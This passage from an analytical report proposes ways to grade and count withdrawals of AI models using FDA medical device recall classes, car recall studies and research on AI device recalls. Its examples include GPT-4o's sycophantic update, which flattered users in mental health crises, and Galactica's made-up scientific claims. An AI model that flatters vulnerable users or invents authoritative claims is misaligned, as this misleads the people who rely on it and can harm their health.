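| OpenAI's prompt edit to GPT-4o | No | ChatGPT took the same requests and answered in a different tone |

The rule depends on how a change affects users, whatever the technique. OpenAI's prompt edit fails the first condition, but an edit that made ChatGPT refuse all questions about medication would pass. Grok's paywall is the most doubtful inclusion, since a company can always have commercial reasons to charge for a feature. It passes because it came amid an outcry over the images and, according to DW, xAI meant it to prevent anonymous abuse. A paywall introduced when there was no outcry would need similar evidence to pass.

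To keep the list manageable, editors could group all the limits that respond to one fault. Google's blocks would then be one entry, and Grok's two sets of limits would be another. Evidence that a limit had failed would go in the same entry as the limit. The OECD's monitor instead created a separate record, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), for the images that Grok made after the January limits. Separate records are reasonable for counting harm, but in a count of withdrawals they could make one failed restriction look like two.

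The rule works least well when developers restrict a feature without announcing it. Thousands of people noticed when Bing began to end their conversations after five turns, but few would notice if a chatbot began refusing one rare kind of request. A list built with this rule will therefore include most large restrictions but few small ones.

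## Grading AI withdrawals with the FDA's recall classes

A list of withdrawals that includes restrictions would put Bing's cap on conversation length next to Grok's limits on sexualised images. Readers would need a way to see that one was far more serious than the other. Car recalls have no grades, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical device recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is.

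### How the FDA grades a recall

FDA staff begin with a health hazard evaluation. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, they consider at least six factors:

1. whether the product has already caused disease or injury;
2. whether any existing conditions, such as a patient's other illnesses, could expose people to the hazard;
3. the hazard to different groups of users, especially those at greatest risk;
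4. how serious the hazard would be for those groups;
5. how likely it is to occur;
6. the immediate and long-term consequences if it does.

Only the first factor concerns harm that has already happened. FDA staff fill in a worksheet from the agency's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, choosing a severity, from life-threatening down to no health consequences, and a probability, from "every time" down to "unlikely". They can mark either as unknown if they don't have enough data. They also note whether similar problems have injured anyone and whether users could easily spot the fault. If new evidence of injuries arrives, they have to repeat the evaluation.

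The result is a recall class. The definitions below follow eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the regulations. The examples and percentages come from *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), for which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, analysed 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

| Class | Definition | Example | Share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability that the product will cause serious health consequences or death | Blood pump catheters that pierced the heart wall | 9% |
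| II | The product may cause temporary or reversible health consequences, or the probability of serious ones is remote | Joint replacement parts in faulty bags, which could make them wear out early | 88% |
| III | The product is not likely to cause health consequences | Breathing circuits with the wrong expiry date on the packaging | 3% |

A Class I recall doesn't have to follow an injury, because the class describes the hazard. In September 2026 the FDA warned about VOCSN ventilators, which could reboot if an internal cable came loose. According to *FDA Issues Early Alert on React Health VOCSN Ventilator Reboot Risk* (2026), the manufacturer had reported no serious injuries or deaths, nobody had reported a reboot during treatment, and the chance of one was remote. The FDA still put a recall for this fault in Class I, according to Recall Atlas' *VOCSN (Japan) recall (Ventec Life Systems,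 Oct 2026)* (2026), an automatic copy of the agency's data. It probably did so because a patient who cannot breathe unaided could die if the ventilator stopped.

A fault can also be Class I when all it does is give wrong information. The FDA's *Medical Device Correction Update Luna® G3 BPAP System (Model LG3800-30VT)* (2026) concerns a breathing device that could report incorrect pressure statistics. EconoTimes' *FDA Lists Class I Recall for Luna G3 BPAP System Devices* (2026) reported that the manufacturer had distributed 7,533 of the devices and that clinicians could have inaccurate records as a result. This is a useful precedent for chatbots, which mostly cause harm through what they tell people.

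### Which actions count as recalls

The FDA defines a recall as the correction or removal of a marketed product that breaks the laws the agency enforces and against which it would take legal action. A correction fixes the product where it is, and a removal takes it somewhere else. Companies can do either voluntarily. GAO found that manufacturers had started all 3,934 recalls themselves, and that the FDA had not ordered a device recall since 1992.

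Wilbon's FDA training slides, *Introduction to Medical Device Recalls*, list five kinds of action that are not recalls: market withdrawals, stock recoveries, routine servicing, enhancements and safety alerts. Most of the FDA's categories have a rough equivalent in AI.

| FDA category | Meaning | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixing a marketed product without moving it | OpenAI's system prompt edit; the GPT-4o rollback; Google's pause of images of people |
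| Removal | Taking a marketed product away from where people use it | Meta's takedown of the Galactica demo |
| Stock recovery | Fixing or removing a product before any of the batch reaches customers | OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Market withdrawal | Correcting or removing a marketed product over a minor violation or none | Retiring an old model for commercial reasons |
| Routine servicing | Scheduled maintenance | Planned maintenance of the computers that run a model |
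| Enhancement | Improving a product that breaks no rule | An update that makes a sound model more accurate |

The rollback could go in either of the first two rows. It resembles a removal because users lost the faulty version, but the FDA defines removal as physically moving a device, and OpenAI only changed the software on its own computers. The rollback is closer to a correction described in the FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014), in which a company installs new software on hospital infusion pumps because a calculation error has been giving patients too little fluid.

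On this mapping, OpenAI's prompt edit is also a correction, although it is not a withdrawal. As with cars, the edit alone could have counted as a recall if the April update had broken the law. Including such edits is a strength of the FDA's categories, because a quiet edit can be a response to the same danger as a public rollback.

The FDA's definition of stock recovery requires that the product has not left the company's control, which is always true of a hosted model, and that the company has not released any of the batch for sale or use. GPT-6.1 Astra meets the second condition because the public never had access to it, but the April update to GPT-4o does not. A model that a developer drops after an A/B test is harder to classify. The FDA does not count devices in certain clinical studies as marketed, but patients in a study normally know they are taking part, while people in an A/B test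 may not.

Whether a change counts as a recall or an enhancement depends on what the company promised. The FDA gives the example of a blood test whose maker advertises 95% sensitivity, meaning it detects 95% of true cases. Restoring the test to 95% after it slips to 90% is a recall, while raising it from 95% to 98% is an enhancement. The GPT-4o rollback is more like the recall, because OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when the update made the model more sycophantic.

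### Reports, checks and termination

A manufacturer must report a correction or removal to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it, if the purpose was to reduce a health risk or to remedy a violation that might pose one. This duty covers hazards at the level of Class I or II, even if user error caused the problem. For Class III, the manufacturer only has to keep records, including its reasons for not reporting.

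OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April 2025, so under this rule its report would have been due by Friday 9 May. It published its detailed account on 2 May, a week earlier. But a report to the FDA must include the number of affected devices and any known injuries, and OpenAI did not say how many people had used the update or whether it had harmed any of them.

The manufacturer may then carry out effectiveness checks to confirm that the people and businesses who received the product know about the recall and have acted on it. The FDA has five levels of check, with Level A meaning that everyone is contacted, Level B more than 10%, Level C 10%, Level D 2% and Level E nobody.

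For a chatbot, the hard part is finding out whether users know the advice they received was unreliable. The FDA's percentages would mean contacting too many people, since 2% of 50 million users is a million. A survey of a few thousand users would be enough to estimate how many had heard about the fault.

A recall ends when the FDA agrees that the company has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the product. The agency aims to close a recall within three months of the company finishing this work, but GAO found that it missed this goal in 74% of cases. Class I recalls took an average of 263 business days to close after the company had finished. FDA officials blamed a shortage of staff.

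A regulator with this power might have kept the GPT-4o case open after the rollback, because the restored version was also sycophantic.

### Early alerts and other recent changes

The definitions of the three classes were unchanged as of August 2026, but the FDA now warns the public sooner. It began a trial of "early alerts" in November 2024. The trial covered only certain kinds of device, such as those used in cardiology and urology (Gonzalez and Walsh, 2025, *How Early is Too Early?*). In September 2025 the FDA extended it to all devices with potentially high-risk faults. The FDA can issue an alert before deciding whether the company's action is legally a recall, according to its page *What is an Early Alert?*

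This fills a gap, because the FDA took an average of 32 business days to classify the Class I recalls that began in 2024. For example, the FDA's *Medline Removes or Corrects All Medline Brand Beds and Accessories* (2026) came out as an early alert on 29 October, warning of fire and suffocation, and the FDA posted the case as a recall on 1 December. Editors of an AI database could likewise publish a provisional entry at once and add the grade later.

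The FDA's recall system is also under strain. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported a 232% rise in Class I recalls between 2020 and 2025. GAO found that the FDA can recommend changes to a manufacturer's plan for a voluntary recall but cannot require them. After GAO's report, Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Jan Schakowsky introduced a bill to improve the recall process, according to MedTech Dive.

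### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models.

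OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, because only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some of those users were very attached to it, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes their attempts to recreate it.

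Good evidence suggests that retiring GPT-4o was an ordinary commercial decision. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day, and those models did not have GPT-4o's reputation for flattery. It also kept GPT-4o available to developers through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In August, OpenAI had restored the model within a day because customers complained, which it should not have done if it thought the model was too dangerous to offer.

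But OpenAI also had safety reasons to retire the model, given its sycophancy and the lawsuits over it. The low usage figure is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks, because only paying customers could still use the model after OpenAI restored it.

When OpenAI moved people to a less sycophantic model, it upgraded its product and reduced a hazard at the same time, so the two motives are hard to separate. The Decoder described GPT-4o's style as "people-pleasing", which helps to explain why some customers wanted it back and why it was risky for others.

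The FDA does not have to guess at a company's motives. A company may remove a product for any reason, but the removal is a recall only if the FDA finds that the product broke the law. A company that believes it is making a market withdrawal should consult the agency if complaints suggest that the product is faulty. Nobody makes that decision for chatbots. On the public evidence, the retirement of GPT-4o is best recorded as a market withdrawal, with a note about the model's known faults. Internal documents from the lawsuits could change that classification if they showed that OpenAI retired the model because of the danger it posed.

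### Grading the three cases

No regulator has graded the GPT-4o update, Gemini's images of people or the Galactica demo. The classes below only illustrate how the FDA's method might apply to them, assuming each product had broken a relevant law.

| Factor | GPT-4o update | Gemini images | Galactica demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries so far | None tied to this version, but some alleged for GPT-4o in general | None known | None known |
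| Conditions that add to the risk | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, eating disorders | None likely | An illness that the reader is trying to understand |
| Group at greatest risk | People in a mental health crisis | No group at particular risk to health | Non-experts who trust its medical claims |
| Seriousness | Could be life-threatening | No likely effect on health | Could be serious if someone acted on a false claim |
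| Likelihood | Remote for most users, unknown for people in crisis | Unlikely | Remote |
| Consequences | Stopping treatment, relapse, lasting injury | Offence and unequal treatment | A bad decision about health |
| Provisional class | II | III | II |

**GPT-4o.** This grade is the least certain, because it depends on whose risk the FDA would measure. In the invented example used earlier, 50 million people use the update, 5,000 of them tell it that they have stopped taking their medication, and it harms 25 of them. Those figures give three very different probabilities:

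| Probability of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| To an average user | 1 in 2 million |
| To a user who mentions stopping medication | 1 in 200 |
| To at least one person among all users | Almost 100% |

The 1 in 2 million risk is clearly remote, which points to Class II. The near-certainty that someone will be harmed would point to Class I, but so would the near-certainty of harm from almost any product with enough users. The 1 in 200 figure is the most useful, because the FDA's third factor gives extra weight to the people at greatest risk.

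A risk of 1 in 200 doesn't clearly belong in any one class. When the FDA orders a recall, it defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not, and 1 in 200 is far below that. But the FDA put the ventilator recall in Class I even though, according to the published notice, a reboot during treatment was a remote possibility. The FDA may have disagreed with that estimate, or it may apply a looser standard when someone could die.

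Class II is the better provisional grade for the GPT-4o update, because most ChatGPT users do not depend on the model the way a patient depends on a ventilator. If good evidence showed that many people in crisis act on its flattering replies, the update would belong in Class I, even without a confirmed death.

**Gemini.** Class III is easy to defend on health grounds because an inaccurate picture of a pope is very unlikely to harm anyone's health. The more important question is whether Google broke any law. If it did not, under the FDA's approach the pause would be a market withdrawal, which has no class.

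**Galactica.** The demo's output included made-up scientific claims and advice to eat crushed glass. Few people would follow that advice, but a subtler mistake about a drug could mislead someone, which puts Galactica in Class II. Class III would be more accurate if nearly everyone who used the demo was testing it and would have checked its claims. Meta closed the demo after two days, but this barely affects the grade because the class describes the danger to people who use the product.

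GPT-4o and Galactica therefore get the same class, although far more people could have used the GPT-4o update. The FDA's definitions do not include the number of products in use, so a Class I recall may cover 50 devices or 50,000. An AI database would need to show the number of potential users next to the grade, or readers might assume the two cases were equally important.

### What a scale for AI would need

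The FDA's method depends on conditions that mostly don't hold for chatbots, one of which is that the product violates a law. Few laws set standards for how a chatbot should behave, so applying the FDA's rule strictly would leave many serious faults ungraded. An AI scale should drop this requirement and record any violation separately, because how dangerous a fault is doesn't depend on whether it is illegal.

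Medical devices also have a defined use, which lets the maker of a ventilator estimate how often a fault will matter. ChatGPT has no single use, but OpenAI could make such estimates for particular situations, such as a user who mentions stopping medication. Editors could then grade a withdrawal by the most dangerous situation that is reasonably common, since an average over all uses would hide the danger.

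The most serious problem is that the FDA grades only harm to health, which is too narrow for cases like Grok's sexualised images of real women and children. The images violated the victims' privacy and dignity whether or not they needed medical treatment, and most of the victims weren't using Grok themselves. A health scale could wrongly put that case in Class II, alongside Galactica.

An AI scale could instead grade psychological, informational and rights harms separately, as in this example:

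| Type of harm | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Could cause or worsen a crisis, such as psychosis or self-harm | Lasting distress or dependence that a person can recover from | Brief upset or offence |
| Informational | False claims that users cannot easily check and may act on in matters of health, money or law | False claims that waste time or mislead readers on less important matters | Mistakes that most people would notice |
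| Rights | Sexualised images of real people, or the loss of an essential service because of a person's group | False accusations, or repeated refusal of a useful service to one group | Minor unequal treatment that the developer soon corrects |

On this scale, the GPT-4o update would rate high for psychological harm. Galactica would rate high for informational harm, because it gave non-experts medical claims they could not easily check. Gemini's historical images would rate low for informational harm. Gemini's refusals to draw white people would rate low or medium for rights, depending on how heavily an editor weighs three weeks of unequal service. Grok would rate high for rights and probably for psychological harm to the people in the pictures.

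The three types of harm also need different evidence. Sexualising someone's photograph without consent violates their rights as soon as the image exists, so editors can count the images and the people in them. Informational harm depends on whether someone believes a false claim and acts on it. Psychological harm is the hardest to measure, because it can build up over months and many of the people affected were already unwell. Editors would need data on the same users over a long enough period to show lasting effects.

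Developers hold most of that evidence, so grades will often be incomplete. The FDA's worksheet allows for this with a box for hazards that staff cannot assess from the available data. For the GPT-4o update, editors could mark the severity as high and the probability as unknown. That would be more accurate than a low grade based only on the lack of confirmed injuries, and it would show which data OpenAI would need to release for a fuller grade.

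## What recall records reveal about defects, and what they miss

A recall class describes how dangerous one defect is. Researchers also study many recalls together to learn which products are most often defective and whether companies improve afterwards. This works well only if the number of recalls depends mostly on the number of defects. But it also depends on how hard a company looks for defects and how willing it is to recall a product after finding a defect.

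Ford issued 152 recalls in 2025, more than any carmaker had in a single year (Wehner and Genovese, *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*, 2025). The old record was 77 (Kelley Blue Book, *Dubious Record Ford Hits 100 Safety Recalls This Year*, 2025). General Motors set it in 2014, during a scandal over ignition switches that was linked to more than 100 deaths. Ford's count was nearly twice as high, but a recall count doesn't measure how much harm the defects caused.

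Galhotra (2025), in *Ford Update on Quality and Recalls*, wrote that the increase in recalls reflected Ford's strategy "to quickly find and fix hardware and software issues". Ford had more than doubled its team of safety and technical experts in two years and was doing much more testing to failure on critical systems such as brakes and steering.

### More recalls from fewer defects

Ford's explanation is at least possible. The number of recalls a company records is roughly

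R = D × s × w

Here D is the number of safety defects in its products, s is the share it finds, and w is the share of those it recalls. Two invented carmakers show how the count can mislead:

| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety defects | 100 | 200 |
| Defects it finds | 90 (90%) | 80 (40%) |
| Recalls | 81 (90% of those found) | 60 (75% of those found) |
| Defects left in cars on the road | 19 | 140 |

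Carmaker B has twice as many defects as Carmaker A but about a quarter fewer recalls, so a buyer who compared them by recalls would choose the more dangerous cars. If B improved its testing enough to find 90% of its defects, its recalls would rise from 60 to 135 even though its cars had not become any worse.

Checking whether this happened at Ford would require a measure of defects that doesn't depend on Ford's own search, such as a survey of owners. The Spokesman-Review reported that Ford owners were having 25% fewer initial quality problems than in 2021. But the best-known survey of this kind, by the research company J.D. Power, covers only the first 90 days of ownership, so it would miss a part that fails in the third year.

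Other evidence counts against Ford. By July, 33 of its recalls that year were second recalls of cars that should already have received new software, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Ford Just Broke the Record for Car Recalls in a Year* (2025). These recalls count the same defect twice because the first repair failed. Without them, Ford still had 56 recalls in little more than half a year, a pace that could have beaten the GM record. NHTSA had also fined Ford after an investigation found that it had recalled cars with faulty rearview cameras too late and had supplied incomplete information, according to Fox Business' *Ford issues record 103 safety recalls in 2025* (2025). Better testing probably explains part of Ford's total, but we can't tell from the total how much.

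### Recalls of medical devices that use AI

Medical devices that use AI provide the recall data most comparable to AI withdrawals. Most of these devices are for radiology. Nearly all reached the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to test the new device on patients first.

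In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a device with an FDA recall number as one event, so a single fault that affected several devices could produce several events.

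Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance. That percentage is a share of recalls; the chance that a device had a recall in its first year was only 3.4%.

The 43.4% figure also exaggerates how early recalls come. Many AI devices are recent, and if the FDA cleared a device in early 2024, any recall by that November was necessarily early. Lee and colleagues describe the figure as about double the one for all 510(k) devices, but the newness of AI devices may explain some of that gap.

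Their survival figures, which allow for how long each device had been on the market, are more reliable. They show that recalls of AI devices do come early but are uncommon at any age. The share of devices without a recall was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five, so the risk of a first recall was about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

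Lee and colleagues then used logistic regression to find which devices were more likely to have been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with some (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, that ratio would imply a recall rate of about 8% for similar devices without it.

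The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (interval 2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch too quickly. Another explanation is that public companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault. Large companies may also have more staff to file recalls. The regression adjusted for a device's validation, clearance year and medical specialty but not for how widely hospitals used it, so it cannot separate these explanations.

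### A second study with a weaker result

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied mostly the same products and found a much smaller effect. They followed 903 devices from FDA authorisation to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. Devices with missing clinical study information had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study, meaning that at any given time, a device not yet recalled was 39% more likely to be recalled if the information was missing. But the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no effect, or with a slightly lower risk.

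Ren and colleagues still report this as an increased risk because they counted any effect with a probability of at least 80% under their model. That standard is loose, since it allows up to a one in five chance that the effect is absent or goes the other way.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| What they modelled | Whether a device had any recall | How long it took to have one |
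| Comparison | No reported validation, against some | Missing study information, against a study |
| Other characteristics in the model | Three | More than 30 |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

The two datasets differ less than these results suggest. In Ren and colleagues' raw counts, manufacturers recalled 13 of 505 devices with a clinical study (2.6%), 17 of 218 without one (7.8%) and 13 of 180 with missing information (7.2%). The odds of recall were about three times as high in each of the last two groups as in the first, which is close to Lee and colleagues' ratio of 2.8. Most of the difference in results must come from Ren and colleagues' later analysis.

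They accounted for many more characteristics, including whether a device combined software with hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that did, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone (hazard ratio 4.45, interval 1.92 to 10.66). If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a published study, some of the risk that Lee and colleagues attribute to missing validation comes from the hardware.

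Ren and colleagues also controlled for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after a device went on sale, which may have hidden part of a real effect of poor validation on recalls. If poor validation leads to faulty results, which lead to complaints and then to a recall, holding complaints constant removes that part of the effect.

Finally, 43 recalls are very few for a model with more than 30 characteristics. To avoid mistaking noise for patterns, Ren and colleagues used a method that assumes most characteristics don't matter and pulls weakly supported estimates towards no effect. This is sensible with so little data, but it makes modest effects hard to detect.

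Lee and colleagues' result is good evidence that devices without reported validation are more likely to appear in the recall database. Ren and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that the lack of validation is the cause. Neither study shows that testing a device on patients would have prevented its recall.

*PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) describes a tool for predicting recalls in which the number of patients in a device's trials was the strongest predictor. The tool uses Lee and colleagues' dataset, so this result mostly shows that a different method finds the same pattern in the same devices, rather than providing independent support for their work.

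The answer also depends on what counts as validation. More than half of the devices in Ren and colleagues' sample had a clinical performance study. But Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% of 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

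Ren and colleagues' figures on the type of problem may be more relevant to chatbots. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices (39%) with a reported usage problem, such as people not using the software as the manufacturer expected, against 3.6% of the rest. The low recall rate for devices that are only software may mean that software has fewer dangerous faults, or that its makers fix such faults with updates they do not call recalls. Lee and colleagues note that their own data leave out such updates.

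### Whether companies learn from recalls

If a recall makes a company more careful, many recalls in one year could lead to fewer defects later. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) examined whether carmakers learn more from voluntary recalls or from ones that a regulator forces on them. People may analyse a problem more thoroughly when they have chosen to deal with it, and get defensive when ordered to. But an outside order may also make a company change its habits.

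Haunschild and Rhee studied all recalls by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999, and tested how voluntary and forced recalls each affected a company's later recall rate. Voluntary recalls reduced later forced recalls more than forced recalls did. They attribute this at least partly to companies learning less deeply from forced recalls. The effect differed between specialist carmakers and those with a broad range of models.

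Measuring learning by the drop in forced recalls leaves some doubt, because a carmaker can reduce them either by making fewer defective cars or by recalling defective cars before the regulator steps in. Suppose a company has ten defects every year. If it used to volunteer five recalls and now volunteers eight, its forced recalls could fall from five to two even though it hasn't learned to build safer cars. Drivers would still benefit, because they would get their repairs sooner.

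*The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) deals with this problem by using measures of safety that do not come from recalls. The study followed 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011, for a total of 459 yearly observations. For each make, it divided the number of vehicles recalled in a year by the previous year's sales, then tracked reliability and injuries over the next two years. Reliability was the number of problems per 100 new vehicles in J.D. Power's survey. The injuries came from federal crash data and included only those due to faults in the vehicle rather than the driver.

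When a make recalled more vehicles, its new cars had fewer problems the next year, and it had fewer injuries and recalls the year after that. Lasting differences between makes, such as Toyota's reputation or Porsche's customers, could not produce this result because the analysis used changes from one year to the next.

The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of vehicles recalled. Kalaignanam and colleagues calculated it twice, once for a make that shares a typical amount of its parts and factories between models, and once for a make with a typical reputation for quality.

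| Outcome | Average | Change, typical sharing of parts | Change, typical reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per 100 new vehicles | – | 2.8 fewer | 0.6 fewer |
| Injuries per million vehicles sold | 69.6 | 6.7 fewer | 3.9 fewer |
| Recalls per year | 7.3 | 0.42 fewer | 0.27 fewer |

A fall of 6.7 injuries is about 10% of the average, and a fall of 3.9 is about 6%. Those would be useful gains, but a one-standard-deviation increase in recalls is huge. It means recalling about four extra vehicles for every one sold the year before, or nearly 1.9 million more vehicles for a make with average sales. An ordinary recall would have a far smaller effect.

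The improvement in new cars is the best evidence of learning, because repairs to old cars can't explain it. The improvement was larger at makes that shared more parts and factories between models, perhaps because they could more easily apply a lesson from one model to the others. It was also larger for brands with a poorer reputation. Kalaignanam and colleagues think a good reputation protects a company from criticism and so weakens its motive to improve.

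Some of the effect could still be chance, since a more normal year tends to follow an unusually bad one. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of food recalls, reports that earlier findings were mixed on whether companies learn from recalls. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in *Product Recall*, reviewed the marketing research and found that nobody had combined the results in a meta-analysis.

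### News coverage and delay

Press attention also affects how many recalls a company makes. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Shi, 2022) compared news reports about the safety of 22 carmakers' vehicles with the recalls those companies made the following month. The data covered 2,501 recalls from June 2009 to December 2020. The study counted a recall as voluntary if NHTSA had not opened an investigation before the company acted.

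When a carmaker went from one safety report in a month to nine, its voluntary recalls rose by 75% of their average level, or about 1.8 vehicles for every 1,000 the company had sold in the past year. The same increase in coverage raised recalls by 76% of the average when the reports were strongly negative, but lowered them by 41% when the reports were hardly negative.

Recalls also generate news, so the researchers had to show that news coverage influenced recalls. Measuring recalls a month after the coverage helped. They also used coverage of environmental, social and governance problems at similar carmakers, reasoning that a scandal at one company draws reporters to its rivals without changing the rivals' cars. That reasoning is fairly good but can fail, because several carmakers may buy the same faulty part from one supplier. A scandal over the part would then bring both more coverage and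 more recalls, even if the coverage didn't influence the companies' decisions.

The researchers found no such effect on recalls that followed an NHTSA investigation, which fits the idea that news coverage influences decisions that managers are free to make. They also found none on voluntary recalls for minor defects. Coverage therefore seems to push companies to deal with dangerous faults. This helps drivers, but it biases the recall data, because two carmakers with identical defects will have different recall records if reporters pay more attention to one of them. AI withdrawals may be even more prone to this bias, since Meta, Google and OpenAI all acted after a public outcry.

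Researchers can reduce the bias by looking only at severe defects. *The dynamic interdependencies among the negativity and the positivity in news* (2024) argues that severe recalls are a more objective sign of poor quality because managers have less freedom when lives are at stake and a recall is obviously needed. However, the news study indicates that even these recalls depend partly on publicity.

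Astvansh, Antia and Tellis point out that managers under pressure may hold back from recalling products, rather than recall more, for fear of looking incompetent. Delays also distort yearly recall counts. If a carmaker builds a fault into its 2022 models, learns of it in 2023 and recalls the cars in 2025, the recall is counted in 2025 even though the fault dates from 2022.

Researchers have only partly measured these delays. In Ren and colleagues' sample, half of the recalls came more than 458 days after the FDA authorised the device. That includes the time before anyone had noticed a fault, so it does not show how long the manufacturer waited after learning of it. *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, a thesis from Trinity College Dublin, examines the manufacturer's decision more directly. It covers 991 American car recalls from 1993 to 2019 and tests whether the content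 of drivers' complaints affected when the company acted, including how closely the complaints matched the defect and how varied they were. Delay is easier to study in cars than in most products because carmakers must give NHTSA a dated history of the evidence behind each recall.

### When recall records are good data about defects

Recall records are most useful when companies must file them, the records give the cause and the number of affected units, and the total number of products sold is known.

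When companies have no duty to file reports, a record mainly shows which of them chose to be open. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Essure, a device for permanent sterilisation. It raised major safety concerns, and its manufacturer, Bayer, took it off the market without a formal recall, so it doesn't appear in recall statistics. *Investigation and analysis of four countries’ recalls of osteosynthesis implants* (2022), a study of bone and joint implants, notes that some companies don't recall defective devices at all and others tell only the hospitals and clinics that use them.

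The duty also has to depend on the fault, not on what the company calls its response. *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) attributes the many alternative terms for a recall to inconsistent definitions. If a company can file a "service update" instead of a recall, it can improve its record just by using a different name. Someone must enforce the duty too, as NHTSA did when it fined Ford.

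A stated cause lets researchers group recalls that share a fault and separate problems that need different remedies. Because Ford's recalls state a cause, anyone can see that 33 of them were repeats. Vague reports can also hide serious faults. Ren and colleagues found 18 devices with at least one problem report that had too little information to classify, and manufacturers recalled nine of those devices. The cause usually comes from the manufacturer, which has an interest in describing it favorably, but outsiders can at least challenge an explanation that is on record.

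Counting affected units instead of recalls can change which problem looks most important. In Lee and colleagues' data, errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 recalls, about two and a half times the 44 caused by delays or loss of function. But the errors affected 935,063 units, only about a quarter more than the 755,647 affected by delays or loss of function.

The number of products on the market matters even more, because without it nobody can calculate a recall rate. Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices that reached the American market from 2008 to 2017. Manufacturers recalled 27.1% of the devices with premarket approval, the stricter route that requires a clinical trial, and 10.7% of those with 510(k) clearance. After allowing for time on the market, the hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval, and 7.3 times as high for the most serious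 class of recall. Counting recalls alone would make 510(k) clearance seem much the riskier route, because devices cleared that way made up 97% of those recalled, but they also made up 99% of all the devices.

The FDA requires stricter approval for high-risk products such as pacemakers, and it more often requires their manufacturers to keep studying them after they go on sale. The extra recalls therefore don't show that stricter approval makes devices worse. Some may come from better detection, as in the example of the two carmakers. Dubin and colleagues add that people are more likely to find faults in devices they use often, which is a reason to record how much people use a product as well as how many units exist.

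None of these conditions reveals a defect that nobody has found, but researchers can sometimes estimate how many there are by comparing two sources. Ren and colleagues checked 903 devices against problem reports to the FDA and safety notices from manufacturers in 18 European countries. They found 16 devices in both sources, 36 only in the FDA reports and 25 only in the European notices. The FDA reports therefore included 16 of the 41 devices with European notices, or 39%. If they also included 39% of all devices with problems, the 52 devices in the FDA reports imply a total of about 133. The two sources together include only 77, so about 56 more would have problems that appear in neither. This estimate is very rough, and it assumes that appearing in one source does not make a device more likely to appear in the other. Widely used devices are probably more likely to appear in both, in which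 case the real number of missing devices is higher.

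## Building a dataset of AI model withdrawals

AI has no equivalent of the product recall registers that manufacturers are legally required to fill. The main AI incident databases record harms and faults, and mention a withdrawal, if at all, as the company's response. Anyone who wants a list of withdrawals has to extract it from records made for another purpose.

### What the incident databases hold

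Three studies have tried to extract this kind of information. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository. It found content removals or product recalls after 121 of them, and permanent or long-term retirements of a product or feature after 47. The first group is broader than withdrawals, since it includes the removal of Australian children's photographs from training data. A rollback like GPT-4o's doesn't clearly fit either group.

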